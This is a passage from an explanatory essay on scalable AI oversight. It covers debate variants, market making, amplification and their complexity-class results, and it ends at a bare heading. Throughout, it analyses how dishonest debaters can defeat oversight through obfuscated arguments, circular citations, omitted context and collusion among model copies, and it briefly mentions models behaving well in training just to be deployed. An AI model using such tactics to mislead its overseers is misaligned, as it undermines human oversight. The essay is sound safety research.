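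The method's main drawback is the work it requires of Alice, who can't leave anything out. If she has written a large piece of software, for example, she has to document how and why every part of it works in enough detail to answer any objection Bob might raise. The method therefore covers only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement on any step very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the debaters' ability.

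### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, brings recursion back but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is wrong, and the debate continues from there.

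In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then offers sub-claims meant to support it, and Bob gives probabilities for these. His new probabilities imply a probability for the claim, which may differ from the one he gave before. Suppose he first gave a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for its sub-claims imply 0.6. If Alice had said that 0.9 was too high, she earns 0.3 on average, multiplied by the weight of that round. If she had said it was too low, she loses the same amount. Bob loses whatever Alice earns. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities.

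This is much like market making, in that one model makes probability forecasts, another is rewarded for finding mismatches, and the judge's answer comes at the end. But Hubinger's adversary is rewarded for moving the forecast in either direction, whereas Alice has to commit to a direction first. She is also rewarded only if Bob's forecasts disagree with each other or with the judge, so she gains nothing by raising new information that Bob has already allowed for.

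In the example of the large number, suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and Bob doesn't know which. He can give each sub-claim ("there is no factor in this range") a probability of 0.9. Because he gives a joint distribution over all ten, he can also say that exactly one of them is false. His probability that x is prime stays at 0, in agreement with the Miller–Rabin test, and Alice can't show that his probabilities are inconsistent. Whichever range she chooses probably contains no factor, in which case Bob's 0.9 is wrong by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten, he can give each part 0.99. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she earns very little.

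Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do something like this. For any strategy of Alice's, there is an estimator whose probabilities Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, and which needs only moderately more computation than she does if she makes few sub-claims at once. The bound on that computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. It builds the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers.

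Bob's defence also works against some honest arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct proof that depends on all 100 of its steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 0.99 probability of being right. If Alice then shows that any one step is right, his probability was off by only 0.01, even though he was wrong about the conclusion. He would give the same probabilities if one step really were wrong. The rewards are therefore almost the same for a sound argument of this kind as for an obfuscated one.

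To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each sub-claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The proof with 100 steps has ρ = 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

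Each round's reward is weighted ρ times as heavily as the previous round's. If Bob gives a false estimate at the start, he must eventually contradict himself or the judge, and Alice then gains more than she has lost so far. A designer could set ρ to 100 to allow longer proofs, but the guaranteed gap between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty shrinks in proportion to 1/ρᵈ over d rounds, so training would need far more debates to detect it.

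Stability matters only for getting true claims accepted. If Alice argues for something false, Bob can still defeat her on average, even if her argument is unstable. Requiring stability means that the method will reject some correct answers, and this would happen most in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

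The guarantee against false claims still has two weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can get an individual question wrong. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best response to it. This order is needed because the proof builds Bob's estimator from Alice's strategy. Training would have to reach this equilibrium, with Bob adapting fully to whatever Alice does.

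### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses while covering the same class of questions. Bob now works out how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn Alice's conclusion, instead of giving probabilities. If her argument is too sensitive to these errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate moves on to it.

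Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them are and do. If the majority claim is really false, at least one sixth of all the papers must be among those she has wrongly counted as supporting it. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds, and his chance of picking a false one is at least

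(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

He doesn't need to know which papers are false. If the check repeats ten times with independent choices, the chance of missing every false one is at most (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single error among the 50 would reverse the majority, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to such an error, without anyone reading a paper. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that we should be suspicious of any argument that relies on uncertain human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. But Alice may be right that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, and she would still have to find a less sensitive argument for it to win.

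This rule uses a measure from the theory of computation called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, such that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support it, one error is enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and the sum is 50. Bob can calculate these weights from the structure of the argument and then pick a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

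The same test rejects the argument about the large number. A factor in any one of Alice's ten ranges would prove her wrong, so ρ is 10. With a limit of 4, she would lose in the first round.

If the debate continues through d levels before reaching something the judge can check, each run has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to catch the error with 95% probability. By comparison, if every claim had 99 sub-claims, a full check of three levels would require 970,299 judgements. In general, Li and colleagues show that a number of runs proportional to ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question, is enough to make the chance of missing an error very small.

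Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and if her answer is false, an honest Bob has at least the stated chance of catching her. This holds for every question, not just on average. But the advantage of honesty in a single run can be small. In the example with three levels, a dishonest Alice might win 63 times out of 64, while an honest one would win every time. Training on single runs would give her very little reason to stop lying, so the designer would have to combine many runs into one verdict.

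Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. To be right at least 95% of the time in the example above, any such method needs at least 58 human judgements (0.9 × 64, rounded up). This lower bound applies when each question at the bottom of the argument is different and no level has a sensitivity below 4. It holds even if the judge can see Alice's entire argument and an honest Bob helps her. To improve on it, a designer would need to assume more about how people judge. Li and colleagues doubt that the known methods for doing this with computer programs would work for people.

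Their result covers less than PSPACE because they assume Bob can do less. Irving and colleagues assumed that Bob could find the false sub-claim, which might be much harder than writing the argument was for Alice. Here he only has to understand how her argument fits together. Alice still has to know the truth about her sub-claims and be able to find an argument that isn't too sensitive.

Some questions may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs methods in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. Li and colleagues explain that these methods work when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers it rests on were wrong, or when the judge's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The computation also has to be fixed in advance, whereas a debater can choose how to divide up a claim during the debate.

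### Debate and market making compared

A yes-or-no question has only two positions to defend, so debate and market making should lead to much the same answer. *AI safety via market making* claims that market making has an advantage on open-ended questions. A debate shows the judge the case for only two answers, which are the most convincing ones if the debaters play well. In market making, the predictor has to forecast what the judge would think after hearing about every position the adversary can make convincing. Hubinger expects the result to be closer to what the judge would believe on full reflection.

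This advantage may be smaller than it seems, because debaters can introduce a third option through their choice of answers. If Hawaii is the best holiday, Bob can open with Hawaii instead of Bali. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate of two statements is enough to find the best destination when the judge can rank any pair correctly. The difference matters more when her comparisons are inconsistent. Suppose that after hearing the arguments she would prefer Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii. Bob can then win by naming the destination that beats Alice's, so the verdict depends on who had to answer first. In market making, the judge gives one overall answer after hearing about all three destinations. That answer could still depend on the order of the arguments, but not on which two destinations were compared.

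Debate is easier for the judge than market making. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that a judge in debate only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while in market making she has to reach the right conclusion herself from the arguments she is shown. Debate can therefore handle larger questions with a transcript of the same length, unless market making has its own form of recursion.

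The schemes also require different kinds of myopia. Debate can require only per-episode myopia, because Bob plans ahead within the episode. When he opens with Bali, he expects Alice to mention the passport and knows how he will respond. Market making requires the stricter per-step myopia.

Irving and colleagues were not very concerned about debaters looking beyond the current debate. They note that what one debater wins the other loses, so remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play. But this assumes that the debaters care only about winning debates, which isn't true of a model that behaves well in training just to be deployed. Hubinger suspects that per-step myopia would be easier to enforce against such a model, because an overseer would only have to detect whether the model plans ahead at all. Enforcing per-episode myopia would require finding out how far ahead it plans. This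 is plausible, but Hubinger gives no evidence that anyone can reliably detect whether a model plans ahead or how far.

Debate could move partway towards per-step myopia if a new pair of debaters took over at every step, a variant that Irving and colleagues consider. A debater would then have no reason to defend a lie told earlier by its own side. But the judge would have to score each statement separately, which is harder than judging the whole debate, just as it is much harder to say which moves in a game of Go were mistakes than to tell who won. Market making gets a score for each step from how the predictor's forecast changes after each argument.

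## How can market making answer questions too large for its judge?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *AI safety via market making* that debate can handle larger questions than market making. If the judge reads t arguments, M can at best forecast what she would think after the t most relevant ones. In theory, a debate of t statements can do better, because its answer can depend on a tree of arguments whose size grows exponentially with t. In terms of complexity classes, market making would reach only NP, as a single-statement debate does, while longer debates reach PSPACE.

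In Shah's example, someone has to add up a list of N numbers, and each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. For 1,024 numbers this takes 1,023 additions, and the judge has to read them all. A debate needs only about ten exchanges, because the debaters can keep halving the list, as in the prime-counting game.

The adversary in market making can't take this shortcut. If it tells the judge that the first half adds up to 26,000, she has no reason to believe it. It could contradict itself in the next round, but she couldn't check the new figure either. Shah added that longer transcripts would remove this disadvantage but require more compute for training.

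### Letting the adversary cite the predictor

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite M's own predictions on smaller questions. Suppose that M and the adversary can both read the whole list, while the judge can add only two numbers at a time. She decides in advance to accept just two kinds of argument:

1. This list contains a single number, so its sum is that number.
2. M's most likely answer is x for the first half of the list and y for the second half, so the whole list adds up to x + y.

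She doesn't check whether x and y are correct. She only checks that x + y is the total the adversary claims.

Suppose the task is to add up the list 7, 5, 9, 2, which totals 23, and M begins by guessing. For the list containing only 7, the judge will answer 7 once the adversary points out that there are no other numbers to add. Any other prediction gives M a higher loss, so training moves M's prediction to 7. The same happens for the lists containing only 5, only 9 and only 2.

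For the pair 7 and 5, the only argument the judge accepts now cites M's predictions of 7 and 5, so she answers 12. For 9 and 2, she answers 11. Once M has learnt both answers, the adversary can cite 12 and 11 in an argument about the whole list, and the judge answers 23. If M had predicted 30, the adversary would earn a reward for this argument and M would have a high loss. After enough training, M predicts 23 before reading any argument, and the adversary can gain no more reward.

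The same reasoning works for a list of any length. M is unexploitable if no argument that the judge accepts would lead her to an answer different from M's prediction. An unexploitable M must be right about every list of one number. Suppose it is also right about every list of fewer than n numbers. Then for a list of n numbers, it is right about both halves, so x and y are correct, and the judge can check their sum herself. The only argument she accepts leads her to the correct total, so an unexploitable M must predict that total. By induction, M is right about lists of every length.

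The judge reads one argument and does one addition, even for a list of a million numbers. The rest of the work happens during training, because M has to give the correct sums for a list's two halves before it can give the correct sum for the whole list. Halving a list of 1,024 numbers until only single numbers remain produces 2,047 lists, counting the original, and M has to give the correct sum for each. It doesn't have to train on every one if it can generalise from other lists.

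### Iterated amplification and HCH

An older proposal, iterated amplification, uses the same kind of recursion without an adversary. A person answers a question with help from the current model, which she can ask smaller questions. The developers then train the model to give the answers that she gave with its help, and she uses the improved model on harder questions. If this process settles, then

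M(Q) = H(Q, M),

where H(Q, M) is the person's answer to Q when she can consult M. This is the condition that Christiano wrote as J = R[J], with M in place of J.

This process should approach an ideal called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person can pass questions to copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes explained it with the example of choosing a holiday. The person might ask one copy which climates she likes, another what the flights cost, and another whether her passport is ready.

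In HCH the person has to find useful sub-questions herself, whereas in market making the adversary can find them for her. A comment on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) explains that amplification requires a person who can either answer any question directly or break it down and combine the answers correctly. Debate requires only that a suitable breakdown exists and that she could check each step of it, provided the debaters are capable enough to find it. Market making with citations is closer to debate in this respect. But the judge still has to know which breakdowns to accept, and in the sum example she had fixed the exact rule beforehand.

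### From sums to any computation

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger proved that the argument about sums extends to every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some computer program always answers correctly in a finite time. The question now describes the state of a program partway through its run, and the judge can work out a single step. If that step ends the run, she sees the answer. If not, the adversary cites M's prediction of how the run will end from the next state. That state has one fewer step remaining, so the induction works as it did for sums.

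The program's memory may grow too large for the judge to read, so the proof lets the models use pointers, which are references to stored text that she can look up piece by piece. Without pointers, Hubinger's proof for market making reaches only EXP, the problems that a program can solve in time exponential in the length of the question. In that version, the adversary cites M's answers to narrow questions, such as which symbol was in a certain memory cell after step i. Even if the run has a trillion steps, i has at most 13 digits.

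Hubinger counts a scheme as reaching a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a strategy under which an optimal model gives the right answer. His first list had amplification reaching PSPACE. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he raised this to EXP by adapting the market making proof. The corrected list includes these results.

| Scheme | Class | Problems in the class |
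|---|---|---|
| Imitating the judge | P | A program can solve them in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | A program can solve them with polynomial memory |
| Market making; amplification with weak HCH | EXP | A program can solve them in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A program can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time |
| Market making with pointers; amplification with strong HCH | R | A program can solve them in some finite time |

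In weak HCH the copies exchange only ordinary text, while in strong HCH they can also exchange pointers. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so a scheme may be more powerful than its place in the table suggests.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes cross-examination, a technique from their 2019 work at OpenAI that addresses arguments that use a word in two senses. A debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, three between 1 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first figure, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the second, 5 and 7. Either defence sounds fine alone, but both count 5. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, stored before the challenge, whether "between" includes the endpoints. The copy doesn't know which figure the opponent will challenge,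 so it can't adapt the meaning to fit the challenge.

### How much the complexity classes show

Like the PSPACE theorem for debate, these results assume models with unlimited computing power and a judge who can solve any problem in P without error. They also assume that she can consult M during training and that training finds the optimum. The judge may be unable to verify M's answer, and trusts it only because she knows that M is optimal. Hubinger notes that debate could answer only questions in NP if it were limited to answers a judge could verify directly.

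Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* questioned how far such proofs apply to real systems. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so a safety argument about models that solve them would not cover any model that people train. Hubinger accepted that arguments about an optimal model may not carry over to real ones. He didn't think this necessarily counted against the schemes, but said they would need guarantees that also hold for models that are not optimal.

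Another objection was that complexity classes describe how the work grows as questions get larger, not how much work a human judge can do. No person can multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. A person can, however, solve a small enough case of a problem that is probably outside P.

The proofs also differ in how closely they resemble the schemes' intended use. In debate's PSPACE proof, two players narrow down a disagreement, which is also what real debaters should do. In Hubinger's proofs, the judge and M simulate a computer one step at a time, and a commenter found them less convincing because nobody expects to use the schemes that way. This seems right, so the table is poor evidence that market making would outperform debate on a question about malpractice. Hubinger suggested treating the proofs as something like analogies. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research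 agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists the conditions under which oversight schemes have desirable equilibria as an open problem.

### When the cited prediction is wrong

Shah's main worry about Hubinger's reply was that the judge has to trust predictions she can't check. Suppose M wrongly predicts 13 for the sum of 7 and 5. The adversary cites 13 and 11, the judge answers 24, and training moves M towards 24 for the whole list. M can recover, but only by first learning that 7 + 5 = 12 and then training on the longer list again. If the judge also let the adversary choose how to split the list, the adversary would have a reason to look for the split with the worst mistake, since this could move M's prediction the furthest.

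Rare mistakes also add up. The answer for 1,024 numbers depends on M's predictions for 1,022 shorter lists of two or more numbers. If each prediction has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a new mistake, the judge will get the right total only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²² ≈ 0.36), ignoring mistakes that cancel out. The induction avoids this problem by assuming that M makes no mistakes.

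Citing only M's most likely answer also hides M's uncertainty. Suppose M treats the obfuscated argument about a large number as the estimator of Brown-Cohen and colleagues does, and gives each of the ten sub-claims a probability of 0.9. M's most likely answer for every range is then "no factor", so a judge who accepts all ten answers will conclude that the number is prime.

Debate also requires some trust. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that the judge has to accept claims about large computations until someone disproves them, which amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. Demski would prefer that the judge evaluate each claim on its merits, although he thinks debate could then handle only problems in NP. If that isn't enough, he suggests letting the judge start new debates on sub-claims to help decide the original debate.

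### Circular support

A wrong prediction can also persist because another wrong prediction supports it. In an example of Shah's, the adversary argues that 8 − 5 = 2 because M predicts that 2 + 5 = 8. When asked for 2 + 5, it argues that the answer is 8 because M predicts that 8 − 5 = 2. Both answers are wrong, but each follows from the other. These sums stand in for much longer equations, where the judge can check the rearrangement but not the result. If the judge hears no other arguments, her answers will agree with M's predictions, and training won't correct either mistake.

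This can't happen in the sum example because every argument cites M on a shorter list. In general, a designer can rule out circles by giving each question a whole-number size and allowing arguments to cite only predictions on smaller questions. The sizes then shrink along any chain of citations, so the chain can't return to an earlier question, and it must end because a whole number can only shrink so many times before it reaches zero. If the judge can check all the smallest questions directly, every chain ends at a question she can check.

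Outside arithmetic, it is often hard to say which of two questions is smaller. In the malpractice case, the adversary might argue that the late drainage caused the injury because M predicts that the wound was already badly infected when the surgeon should have drained it. When asked whether the wound was badly infected by then, the adversary might argue that it was, because M predicts that the delay caused the injury. Each answer is reasonable evidence for the other, and neither question is obviously smaller.

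Amplification has the same weakness. Suppose someone asks HCH for 100 + 100, and the human inside HCH asks a copy for 2 × 100. That copy asks another for 100 + 100, and this last copy, who can't consult anyone, guesses 150, so HCH answers 150. Allowing more consultations lengthens the chain, but the answer still depends on the last guess.

A model that answers 150 to both questions satisfies the equation M(Q) = H(Q, M), as does a model that gives any other number to both. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that Christiano's equation has at least one solution, but it doesn't rule out others. Hubinger acknowledged that HCH can have several fixed points if people don't break questions into smaller ones. The answer could then depend heavily on whatever feature of training selects among these fixed points. If every sub-question is smaller than the question it came from, the induction that worked for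 sums leaves only one solution.

Hubinger believed the judge could, at least in theory, ensure that sub-claims get smaller for anything a computer can work out. Shah replied that the judge wouldn't manage this in practice, and compared the claim to saying that a person could in theory specify a reward that captures everything they want. But he also thought circles might not matter, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer and it would be surprising if M had made matching mistakes in all of them. For instance, the adversary could count up from 5 to 8 to show that the difference is 3. Both wanted to see experiments.

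### Building up from what the judge can check

Another commenter on Hubinger's post argued that correct answers would spread from easy questions to harder ones during training. Suppose the adversary has supported a wrong total with a roundabout subtraction. In the next round it can reply that the last number is 12 and M predicts 143 for all the others, so the total is 155. The judge should find this more convincing because it is a direct calculation. If she knows that a partly trained M is more reliable on simpler questions, she has another reason to prefer this argument. Once M is right about short lists, these arguments make it right about slightly longer ones. The commenter conceded that the idea is less natural where it isn't clear which cases are simpler.

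Hubinger suggested auditing some of the cited predictions at random. Each time the adversary cites M's prediction on a sub-question, that sub-question would have some chance of getting its own full conversation, and the judge's answer at the end would train M. The designer could also make audits more likely for the sub-questions where they would be most useful. If each argument cites two predictions and each has a 10% chance of an audit, with the same rule applying inside the audits, a question needs only about 1.25 conversations on average, including audits.

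But audits that start from large questions almost never reach the smallest ones. With a list of 1,024 numbers, they would reach a single number for only about one list in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Training would therefore also have to include many small questions directly. Audits don't eliminate circular arguments either, because an audit of 2 + 5 may end with the judge accepting an argument that cites 8 − 5.

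Debate has an advantage here because its transcript follows a chain of sub-claims, so an opponent can point out a circular argument if the circle is short enough to fit in the transcript. For longer circles, a commenter proposed that debaters should have to give up some of their score each time they pursue a sub-claim. The judge trusts a disputed claim only if one of the debaters follows it down to something she can check. Suppose a debater loses one point for each step and gains ten for proving a claim. An honest debater who reaches something the judge can check in three steps gains seven points overall. A debater with a circular argument keeps losing points until the debate ends and never gains the ten. The opponent only has to offer a different answer, without finding the circle or giving up any points. If neither debater gives up points, the judge trusts neither answer. The same rule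 also defeats arguments that go on forever without repeating themselves.

Market making can't simply adopt this rule, because it has no second player, and a conversation can end with a citation that nobody follows up. A designer could get a similar effect by giving each question a budget and letting arguments cite M only on questions with a smaller budget. At a budget of zero, the judge would answer "unsettled" unless she could check the claim herself. Adding 1,024 numbers would need a budget of ten. The claim that 8 − 5 = 2 would remain unsettled at any budget if its only support was circular. A true answer would also remain unsettled if its shortest sound argument needed more steps than the budget allowed.

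## What should the adversary be rewarded for?

Hubinger's adversary earns reward by moving M's prediction in either direction. While working on this idea, he noticed that it resembled an older one of Katja Grace's. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace imagines that you want the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow some plan. An expert has plenty of evidence, but you don't trust her. You can verify that each piece she shows you is real, but she decides which pieces to show, so she can probably make a case for either answer. You also can't pay her extra for telling the truth, because you don't know what the truth is.

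Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time you change your mind within a set period. If the expert stops while the rest of her evidence would overturn your view, she misses the payment she would have earned by showing you the rest. Her best strategy therefore leaves you with the conclusion that her full evidence supports, even if you haven't seen all of it. Grace thinks the scheme only requires that you have some chance of changing your mind when you see everything. She also thinks it would work for questions about what you ought to do, even if the expert doesn't share or understand your values.

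You could cheat the expert by listening to her, privately changing your mind and refusing to admit it. To prevent this, Grace suggests that you commit to acting on your stated belief when the period ends, or to betting on it. Market making doesn't need this safeguard, because the stated belief comes from M, whose loss depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, so hiding a change would not lower it.

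### Splitting and reversing

Paul Christiano eventually decided that Grace's scheme was untenable, according to *AI safety via market making*. He objected that an expert who plans ahead would earn the most by splitting her information into arbitrarily small pieces.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33, that a house is worth its price. A surveyor knows six facts in favour of the house and six against. Each favourable fact triples her odds and each unfavourable one divides them by three, so hearing all twelve returns her to 0.33. The surveyor's pay depends on the order in which he presents the facts. The table shows his earnings under Grace's rule, which counts each crossing of 0.5 as a change of mind, and under Hubinger's, which adds up the movements in probability.

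| Order of the facts | Changes of mind | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve at once | 0 | 0 |
| Six favourable, then six unfavourable | 2 | 1.33 |
| One favourable, one unfavourable, and so on | 12 | 3.20 |

If he could also split each fact into two, each half as strong, he could get 22 changes of mind out of the same evidence.

The buyer still ends at 0.33 in every case, as Grace's argument implies, and in AI training a large reward uses up no resources. The harm arises when the number of statements is limited. Suppose the surveyor can make only eleven. If he alternates between favourable and unfavourable facts, each statement changes her mind, and the eleventh leaves her at 0.6. He could correct this by adding the last unfavourable fact to his eleventh statement, but the two facts would then cancel out and he would lose a payment. The strategy that earns him the most therefore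 leaves her with the wrong conclusion. A market making conversation that stops after a set number of rounds could go wrong in the same way.

A better predictor would not remove the incentive to split. Suppose the judge will answer yes if most of three laboratory tests came back positive. Each result is equally likely to be positive or negative, and M hasn't seen any of them. An adversary that reports all three at once moves M from 0.5 to 0 or 1, for a reward of 0.5. If it reports them one at a time, the first result moves M by 0.25, and so does the second, which takes M either to certainty or back to 0.5. Half the time M is back at 0.5, and the third result then moves it by another 0.5. The average total is

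0.25 + 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75,

although M's probability is exactly right at every step. With 101 tests the average total is about 4.0, and it keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of tests.

Hubinger proposes making the adversary myopic at each step, so that it ignores later rewards and gains nothing by splitting its information. A myopic surveyor would present all six favourable facts at once, because together they produce a movement of 0.66, while one alone produces 0.27. In the next round he would reverse himself and present all six unfavourable facts for the same reason, but the buyer would have heard everything after two rounds. Hubinger considers the need for a myopic adversary more an advantage than a drawback, since he thinks nearly every other proposal also needs some form of myopia.

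Christiano's own proposal for using clever but untrustworthy experts relies on replacing them. In Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, which draws partly on discussions with Grace, he describes an employer who hires one team to propose a plan and another to convince her that it is bad. If she rejects the plan, a new team should write the next one. Otherwise the original team could benefit from having its first plan rejected, much as the surveyor benefits from reversing himself.

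### A claim without its context

An expert who has only one chance to speak may still do best by leaving something out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with a buyer of information who has to forecast an event. Suppose she thinks a bank has a 0.1 probability of failing. A seller knows that customers withdrew a lot of money last month, and this fact alone would raise her probability to 0.4. He also knows that many of them withdraw money every December. If he told her both facts, her probability would rise only to 0.2.

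If the seller earns whatever movement he causes, he gets 0.3 for the claim alone and 0.1 for the claim with its context. Per-step myopia doesn't help. A seller who planned ahead might reveal the context later for another 0.2, whereas a myopic one has no reason to care whether it ever comes out.

The buyer is right to move to 0.4, given what she knows. In the distribution that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use, the weakening context is present in a third of the cases where someone could make the claim. The probability of the event is 0.2 in those cases and 0.5 in the others, which averages to 0.4 across all of them. The seller profits because he knows which case this is.

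They measure the seller's gain by the logarithmic score instead of by distance. If the event happens, the claim alone improves the buyer's score by log 4, or 1.39, and the claim with its context improves it by log 2, or 0.69. Averaged over both outcomes, using the buyer's own probabilities after each disclosure, the gain is 0.31 for the claim alone and 0.04 for the claim with its context. So a proper scoring rule still rewards the seller more for leaving out the context if the buyer applies it as soon as she hears the claim.

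Market making gives some protection, because the next round rewards the adversary for supplying the missing context. M might even have information about the December withdrawals already and predict something close to 0.2 as soon as it reads the claim. But the last round has no later argument to correct it, so if the adversary can move the judge further by leaving out context in that round, a reward for movement encourages it to do so.

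### Valuing each argument in hindsight

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making with what they call the marginal-value mechanism, in which the judge values each argument only after hearing all of them. Many copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, contribute one argument each, and the process ends when the next copy has no expected gain from adding another.

Let aₙ be the action the judge would choose after the first n arguments, U(a) the payoff from an action, and cₙ the price of the nth argument. If there are N arguments in total, the copy that made the nth one receives

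Rₙ = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | all N arguments] − cₙ.

The vertical bar means that the judge estimates this difference using everything she has learnt by the end.

For the bank, suppose the action is stating a probability, the payoff is the logarithmic score, and making arguments carries no penalty. The rewards are then as follows.

| First argument | Next argument | Reward for movement | Reward in hindsight |
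|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | None | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Claim alone | Context | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Claim with context | None | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The last two columns show the rewards for the first argument. A copy that leaves out the context risks a loss, because the next copy can earn 0.09 by supplying it, so the first copy does better to include the context itself.

The hindsight rewards also remove the benefit of splitting. When the judge adds up the rewards for a whole conversation, each intermediate action appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last remain:

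R₁ + … + R_N = E[U(a_N) − U(a₀) | all N arguments] − (c₁ + … + c_N).

If there were no penalty for making arguments, the surveyor would earn nothing overall for his twelve facts in any order, because the buyer's final judgement is the same as her initial one. The adversary would earn a total of log 2, or 0.69, for the 101 tests, however it divided them up.

Copies could still raise the total by agreeing to withhold information from the judge. If none of them mentions the December withdrawals, the claim earns 0.31, while the whole truth earns 0.04. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of copies, so that another can always enter and break such an agreement. This should discourage collusion among copies that care only about their own reward, but it is less reassuring if copies of the same model tend to cooperate.

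Their theorem describes what happens in equilibrium, when every copy chooses its best argument given how the later ones would respond. The first copy makes an argument that nobody can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. An addition is unprofitable if a later copy could answer it with a reply that nobody could profitably answer in turn. Among such opening arguments, the first copy picks the one that seems most valuable to the judge once she has seen it. In the bank example, that is the claim with its context. The result resembles debate, where a strong opening survives whatever the opponent says next.

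However, rewarding arguments that survive criticism can also reward unsound ones whose flaws nobody can explain. On Arbital, Christiano compares rewarding a team for a plan that sounds good to its employer, whatever critics say later, with rewarding it for a plan that withstands their criticism. He prefers the first option if it works, even though the employer may have to reject many bad plans. A team that isn't rewarded for surviving criticism has no reason to design its plan so that critics can't explain its faults.

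Hindsight rewards would also change what M learns. Hubinger's adversary earned 0.60 for the medical jargon that moved M from 0.30 to 0.90, and the judge's answer of 0.30 then corrected M. If the adversary were rewarded for improving M's forecast, it would earn −1.03 for the same jargon and avoid such arguments, so M would get less practice at resisting them. The lost practice matters less if users will only ask the predictor questions than if it will also read other people's arguments.

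### When a true argument costs too much to defend

The equilibrium argument is not necessarily the one that would help the judge most. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample, which we can picture as a choice between two treatments.

At first the usual treatment seems better, with an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0 for a new one. A trial result reverses these values. An objection to the trial reverses them again, and a detailed rebuttal of the objection makes the new treatment seem better again. The new treatment is in fact better, given all the information available to the model. The trial result and the objection have low presentation costs, but the rebuttal has a cost of 100.

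Suppose a copy presents the trial result. The next copy can earn about 1 by raising the objection. Answering the objection would earn a third copy 1 − 100 = −99, so nobody does, and the judge goes back to the usual treatment. Since she now thinks the trial result misled her, the copy that presented it gets about −1. A copy that expects this does better to say nothing, so the judge never hears about the trial.

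The outcome changes if the difference between the treatments is large enough, say 150 instead of 1. The rebuttal would then earn 150 − 100 = 50, so a third copy would make it. The second copy predicts this and doesn't raise the objection, because doing so would lose it about 150. The first copy can then safely present the trial result, and the 100 is never deducted.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge never loses more than it would cost to defend the right answer, but they haven't done so. Even if they do, the guarantee's usefulness would depend largely on how high that cost is. In training, the price of an argument could represent the judge's reading time, and a short misleading objection can take a long time to answer. Obfuscated arguments are an extreme case, since it may be impossible to answer them thoroughly.

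### Penalising defeated arguments

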